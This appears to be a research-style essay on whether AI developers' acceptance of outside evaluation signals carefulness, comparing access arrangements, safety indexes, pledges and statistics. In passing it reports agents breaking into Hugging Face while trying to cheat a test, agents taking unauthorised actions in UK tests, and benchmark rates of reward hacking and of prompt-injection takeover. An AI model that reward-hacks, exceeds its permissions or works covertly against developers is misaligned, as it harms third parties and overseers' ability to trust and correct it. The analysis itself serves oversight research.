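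Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. The work with Accenture is also at an early stage.

OpenAI announced its arrangements 65 days after Altman's promise. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for misbehaviour that the company's tests missed. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

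| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Promised as ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Only employees OpenAI has authorised | OpenAI decides on requests for more |
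| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can publicly dispute | Redactions allowed, though not just because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions allowed; no results on internal-only models |

Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Some of Apollo's terms are reported in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But it can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential.

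Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports her remarks and OpenAI's response that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad the programme existed but wrote that it didn't meet Altman's commitment.

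OpenAI also fired three safety employees that autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a reprinted CNBC report. One, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Whoever is right, the firings may make colleagues slower to talk to embedded evaluators, who have little advantage over off-site ones if employees don't confide in them.

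Anthropic has so far delivered more of what it promised, but I would not read too much into the gap. It had a head start, having worked with METR on several reviews of its risk reports over the previous year. According to Reuters' sources, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish on 5 October, and Anthropic softened its position only in the following days. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. If the sources are right, Anthropic spent weeks seeking some control over publication after promising evaluators could publish "without editorial control", and perhaps gave way because the promise was too prominent to break.

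OpenAI's arrangement looks more independent in some respects. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025. The open letter's first condition is that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

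### The White House accord

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Companies that sign agree to four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes in some detail:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
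2. An internal team checks that the controls work and gets any problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of reports and oversees the repairs.

The accord specifies no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own, much as the electricity companies in Climate Challenge chose their own goals. It also has no formal enforcement mechanism. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". None of the four layers, as both accounts describe them, establishes how much the auditor may see or whether its findings will be published.

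Signing therefore reveals very little about a company. Signatories appeared beside the president and did not have to give up anything immediately. Even a careless company would have wanted to look cooperative while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry. Meta signed along with everyone else, though it still had no testing agreement with the US center.

The accord became somewhat easier to check on 3 December, when officials met the signatories. The White House listed SpaceX where earlier reports had named xAI. According to Reuters, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they would implement their internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance by the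 same date. Reuters didn't report any company's progress.

Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have already met the requirement for an outside evaluator, so the December deadline mainly tests the other four developers. The deadline is easy to meet. If 95% of careful developers and 85% of careless ones would hire an evaluator in time, meeting it raises an outsider's belief that a developer is careful only from 50% to about 53%, while missing it lowers that belief to 25%. Employee-like access is harder to provide. If 60% of careful developers and 15% of careless ones would provide it, doing so raises the same belief from 50% to 80%.

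The accord may also have weakened Altman's more demanding pledge. OpenAI said that its November programme supported its commitments under the accord, but Mowshowitz noticed that it did not mention the pledge. He thought the programme plausibly satisfied the accord. A company that has fallen short of a demanding promise of its own can now point to a modest one that everybody made, and outsiders who judge it by the accord will think it has kept its word.

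Political pressure might push every signatory into meeting the accord's dates, but it would take much more to make a careless company let outsiders read its internal records and publish what they found. That is a good reason to keep the two standards apart when the dates arrive.

### What an outsider could check

Much of the evidence will have to come from the companies and their evaluators, but an outsider with patience could find out a good deal:

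- Who the auditor is, whether the company pays it, and what other business the two do together.
- When the work began, how many people are doing it and for how long. An auditor hired on 30 December may not have started.
- Whether the auditor can publish without approval, and whether it publicly disputes any redactions.
- What access it asked for and didn't get. Transluce has promised to report which of its requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions.
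- Whether evaluators can speak to any employee who approaches them, without the company's permission.
- Whether the board committee met by 31 January, who sits on it, and whether the company published its minimum standards.
- Whether short pilots lead to anything longer. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early 2027, but haven't settled the details.
- Whether the company changed anything expensive because of a finding.

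The last would be the most informative but is probably the hardest to establish, because companies can say they had already planned an expensive change.

State law offers another check. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) explains that California's frontier AI law, passed in 2025, makes developers disclose the evidence behind their safety practices and lets government bodies verify it. A developer can't earn much credit for obeying a law. But if the state found a serious problem at a company whose chosen evaluators had reported none, outsiders would have reason to doubt the evaluators' access or independence.

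## Whether access matches other evidence of how developers behave

If access reveals how careful a developer is, the developers with the best access records should also do well on evidence unrelated to government testing. Two research groups have rated the companies' policies, a testing firm has compared how their models behave, and there is some evidence from 2026 of how the companies act under pressure. Neither group's ratings cover all six large Western developers. Both also give some credit for outside testing, so they would agree slightly with the access record even if access revealed nothing about how careful a developer is.

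### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies, including all of the six except Microsoft. The institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, and its staff gathered evidence for this fourth edition up to 3 June 2026. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six domains, from safety policies to the treatment of whistleblowers. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew about, giving each indicator the weight they thought right. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain grades, on a scale where 4 is an A.

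Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both C grades. Meta got 1.32, a D+, and xAI failed with 0.65.

Outside testing before release is one of six indicators in the Risk Assessment domain. It would make up a thirty-sixth of the overall score if the reviewers weighted the indicators equally, and at most a sixth however they weighted them. Leaving out the whole domain doesn't change the order of the developers. The other five letter grades average about 2.6 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI, 1.9 for Google, 1.0 for Meta and 0.4 for xAI.

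A less direct kind of circularity is harder to remove. The reviewers relied mainly on what companies publish, and the Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also counts answering its own survey as an indicator. A company with an open culture might let governments test its models, publish long safety reports and answer surveys, and would look good on all of these measures even if it wouldn't give up any money for safety.

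The Index's grading sheets also list who tested each company's flagship model. They list the UK institute for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and both government offices and several private evaluators for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They list three private firms for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and eight for Meta's Muse Spark, but no government for either. They list no testers for xAI's Grok 4.1. Governments may still have tested these last three models, since the sheets depend on what the companies disclosed.

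Meta did better than OpenAI on one detail. According to the sheets, outsiders finished testing Muse Spark before Meta's staff began using it widely, whereas OpenAI's outside testers finished only after GPT-5.5 was in broad internal use. This conflicts slightly with the Index's main text, according to which only OpenAI disclosed the order of events. A company without a government testing agreement may therefore have given outsiders access earlier than one that had worked with both governments for two years.

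### Meta and xAI in the wrong order

The Index and the access record differ most clearly on Meta and xAI. xAI signed a testing agreement with the US center in May 2026, and Meta had not signed one by early December, yet Meta scored twice as high on the Index. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI ranked fourth and Meta sixth in the previous edition. By July 2026, Meta had risen to fourth and xAI had fallen to seventh, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

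The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking the danger thresholds in its policy to its decisions about releasing models. If they are right, at least one developer that accepts government testing is careless by most people's standards. The claim that acceptance has become uninformative requires at least one such developer.

There are reasons to be cautious about xAI's grade. Grok 4.1 dates from November 2025, six months before the agreement, so the grade for testing can't reflect anything xAI changed when it signed. The new edition also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military work, to a domain that xAI failed. Reviewers in that domain cited reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of minors on a large scale, which is a serious failure but a different one from mishandling a model that can break into computers.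 This was also the first edition of the Index for which xAI didn't answer the survey.

Even so, only a large correction would reverse the order. Someone who judged which company was more careful by the signatures of May 2026 would have chosen the one with the worse grade in five of the six domains. Both companies got an F in the sixth, existential safety.

### The 2023 White House commitments

An older rating covers Microsoft but not xAI. In 2023 and 2024 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 16 AI companies, on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about three quarters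 of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73% and Meta 67%. The average for all 16 companies was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. A company got no credit for keeping a commitment if it published nothing about it, although most of the commitments didn't require publication.

OpenAI and Anthropic met all three indicators on red-teaming. Google and Meta showed that they had used both internal and external testers, but not that the tests had covered every risk on the White House's list. Microsoft got credit only for internal testing. Meta did as well as Google and better than Microsoft on these indicators, but in late 2026 it was the only one of the three that still had no agreement with the US center.

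Another indicator, for sharing information with the government, is openly circular because companies got the point for signing their 2024 agreements with the US center. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got it. Without that indicator, OpenAI has 83%, Anthropic and Google tie at 79%, Microsoft has 76% and Meta has 69%. Anthropic's lead over Google in the published scores therefore came entirely from signing its agreement.

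Wang and colleagues also found that earlier signatories scored higher. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Early joiners of Climate Challenge also did better than late ones. The researchers suspect that the July signatories' business practices already fit the commitments better. But Inflection AI also signed in July and scored only 37%. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes advice on meeting such commitments, so some of the difference may come from having the money and help to document things properly.

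### Testing the models instead of the companies

A careless company can write a good policy, so tests of how models behave are useful even when they cover less. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan published results from 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, although it developed some new benchmarks with Nvidia.

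One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the longest history of American testing, had far lower rates than xAI and Google, which signed in 2026.

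The ranking was different on another benchmark, which measures how often an attacker can take over a model by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. Anthropic's models were close behind.

The reward hacking result is probably more relevant to recent accidents, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. But the comparison is uneven, because Flash is Google's smaller and cheaper line, while Astra is OpenAI's flagship. Even a fair comparison would leave the cause unclear. Government testers spent months finding weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, and the companies may have learned from that work. If testing led to the good results, they would be a reason to do more of it, but not evidence of why a company agreed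 to be tested.

### Pledges to pause

Anthropic had promised to stop developing a model if it became too dangerous, which is potentially the most expensive promise a developer can make. Its February 2026 safety policy commits it only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors are doing, according to the Future of Life Institute.

The Index reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. One reviewer complained that the developers' policies no longer require strict application "when competitors do not apply similar practices". xAI isn't in this group, but its thresholds were so loosely tied to decisions that it had little commitment to weaken.

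Three of the developers with the longest record of government testing retreated from their promises, as did one that had no American agreement. On this evidence, a long access record doesn't predict that a company will honor a promise that is hard to keep.

It is less clear how badly the retreat reflects on Anthropic. Anthropic gave itself permission to avoid the largest sacrifice its policy could have required. But a developer that never intended to pause could have kept the old wording, enjoyed the credit and broken the promise if a pause was ever required. Anthropic instead took the criticism early, and one reviewer blamed it for undermining safety policies across the industry. A company interested only in its reputation would have wanted to avoid that. But Anthropic may have expected to reach its limits soon and not wanted to be caught breaking its word.

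The Index describes one real sacrifice from the same months, when Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract over its limits on military use. This is better evidence that a developer will make sacrifices than signing a testing agreement. But those limits concern how customers use a model rather than whether the model is safe, and the same reviewers criticised Anthropic's other military work.

### Accidents during tests

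The incidents of summer 2026 look bad for the developers with the best access records. OpenAI had been giving its models to the US center for nearly two years when its agents attacked Hugging Face. In August the UK institute caught agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions in its tests.

Part of the explanation must be that these developers are tested more. Agents can only misbehave in tests that someone runs, and the institute can only catch agents that companies give it. A developer that never ran cybersecurity tests would have avoided an accident like the Hugging Face attack, but it would also have known less about what its models could do. However, a very careful developer would presumably have isolated the test better.

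What outsiders should infer from an incident depends on who reports it. Suppose a careful developer has a 20% chance of a serious incident in a given year and discloses 80% of its incidents, while a careless developer has a 40% chance and discloses 20%. Then 16% of careful developers and 8% of careless ones would disclose an incident that year. Outsiders who initially see a 50% chance that a developer is careful should raise that to 67% after it discloses an incident.

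If the victim or an outside tester reports every incident, the developer's honesty no longer affects the result. Outsiders would hear about incidents at 20% of careful developers and 40% of careless ones, so news of an incident should lower their belief that a developer is careful to 33%. The institute's August findings are an example of this second case. But they implicated both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they don't distinguish between the two, and they provide no evidence about developers whose agents weren't tested.

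Counting incidents would probably rank developers by how closely people were watching them. Comparing the number of incidents outsiders found per test would be fairer, but nobody outside the two governments knows how many tests each developer's models have been through.

### The records side by side

The table sets each developer's access record beside the other evidence. The Index's highest possible score is 4.3.

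| Developer | Access record | AI Safety Index | White House commitments | Pledge to pause | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed with the US center in 2024; disclosed deep access | 2.28 | 83% | Weakened | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Anthropic | Signed in 2024; disclosed deep access; kept Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute | 2.66 | 80% | Weakened | 4.1% (Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5) |
| Google | Signed in 2026; early access for the UK institute, but late with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.01 | 77% | Weakened | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
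| Microsoft | Signed in 2026 | Not rated | 73% | Not rated | Not reported |
| Meta | No known agreement with the US center | 1.32 | 67% | Weakened | Not reported |
| xAI | Signed in 2026 | 0.65 | Not a signatory | No retreat noted | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

OpenAI and Anthropic take the top two places on every numerical measure, as one would expect if early and deep access revealed carefulness. The pattern does not hold among the other companies. Of the three that signed in 2026, Google does fairly well on policies and xAI does very badly. Meta, which has not signed, falls between them.

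The access column also reflects more than the developers' choices. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 because the US government had asked for a chance to assess it. Counting this as voluntary cooperation would credit OpenAI for a decision that was partly the government's.

### How little six developers can prove

A rank correlation is the usual tool for checking whether access and the ratings match more closely than chance would produce. It compares two orderings of the same things, and is 1 if the orderings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

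With six developers, the rank correlation is 1 − S/35, where S is the sum of the squared differences between each developer's two ranks. If the orderings differ only because two neighbours have swapped places, two developers are each out by one rank, so S is 2 and the correlation is 0.94. With two separate swaps of neighbours, S is 4 and the correlation is 0.89.

Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Six developers can be put in 720 different orders. Compared with a fixed ordering, 12 of these give a correlation of 0.89 or more and another 12 give −0.89 or less, a total of 24, or 3.3%. The next lower possible value is 0.83, and 42 orders, or 5.8%, are at least that extreme. The match therefore has to reach 0.89 to be significant, which means the two orderings can differ by at most two swaps of separate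 neighbouring pairs.

The actual data are weaker, because each rating covers only five of the six developers. Five developers can be put in 120 orders, so without ties only a perfect match or a perfect reversal would be statistically significant. But OpenAI and Anthropic are tied because they signed with the US center at the same time, and Google, Microsoft and xAI are tied because they signed together on another date.

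The correlation between signing order and score on the Index is 0.79, but 16 of the 120 possible orders (13%) would give a correlation at least as strong, whether positive or negative.

The White House scores match the signing order as closely as possible, but the match isn't significant. Because of ties, four of the 120 possible orders fit equally well and another four fit equally well in reverse, so a match this close in either direction would occur by chance 6.7% of the time. Someone who was sure in advance that access could only go with better ratings might ignore the reversals and get 3.3%. But the scores include a point for signing with the US center, which makes the comparison circular. Without that point, Anthropic and Google tie, eight orders fit equally well, and this figure also rises to 6.7%.

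Access can also be ranked by measures other than signing with the US center. Google DeepMind would come first if developers were ranked by the earliest known British tests, and Meta might place above Microsoft if they were ranked by how many outside firms tested a flagship model. With only five developers and several reasonable rankings, someone could find a ranking that supports almost any conclusion.

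With more developers, a weaker correlation would be statistically significant, about 0.65 with ten and about 0.45 with twenty, but there aren't twenty companies building frontier models. Counting models instead of companies helps less than it seems to, because ten models from one developer share the same managers and policies, so they aren't ten independent observations.

The ratings can't show whether access is informative, because these calculations could easily miss a real relationship. The details of a few cases, such as xAI's failing grade soon after it signed, may be more useful than a statistic about all of them.

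### Whether a developer's type stays the same

All of this assumes that each developer is careful or careless and stays that way. The workers in Spence's model have a fixed productivity, but a company can change its chief executive, its policies or its view of the competition. A signal from 2024 might have been accurate then and wrong two years later.

Several changes in the Index are hard to explain as observers slowly learning a developer's fixed type. Reviewers noticed that Meta took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after its leadership changed. Four developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. OpenAI changed its position on an Illinois AI bill within a month.

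If developers' types can change, old evidence about them loses value faster the more often they change. Suppose outsiders were 90% sure in 2024 that a developer was careful, and that each year there is a 10% chance of its type changing in either direction. Without new evidence, their belief should fall to 82% after one year and about 76% after two. If the chance of a change is 25% a year, it should fall to 70% and then 60%. The August 2024 agreements may well have been informative about OpenAI and Anthropic when they were signed, but by late 2026 they deserve much less weight than what each company did with its latest release.

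Competition poses a harder problem than new management does, because under the revised pledges a developer's behavior depends partly on its rivals. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both said they supported having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute points out that every such proposal requires several companies in several countries to stop together, and that nobody has offered to go first. A company like this would be careful only if the others were, so it couldn't be classified as careful or careless without knowing how its rivals behave.

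Outsiders can only see how such a company behaves now, while its rivals are racing, and this may make it look worse than it would be under an enforceable agreement. It might accept strict testing if a law imposed it on every company, but resist it fiercely if it had to go alone.

The companies' ranking has been more stable than this might suggest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the top three places in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the Index. They also led the White House scores, which used evidence from 2024. The method partly explains this stability, since mostly the same reviewers graded both editions and the leading companies publish the most. But if developers' types changed from month to month, the top three would probably have changed more. Meta and xAI, which ranked lower, moved more, and the most recent evidence matters most for them.
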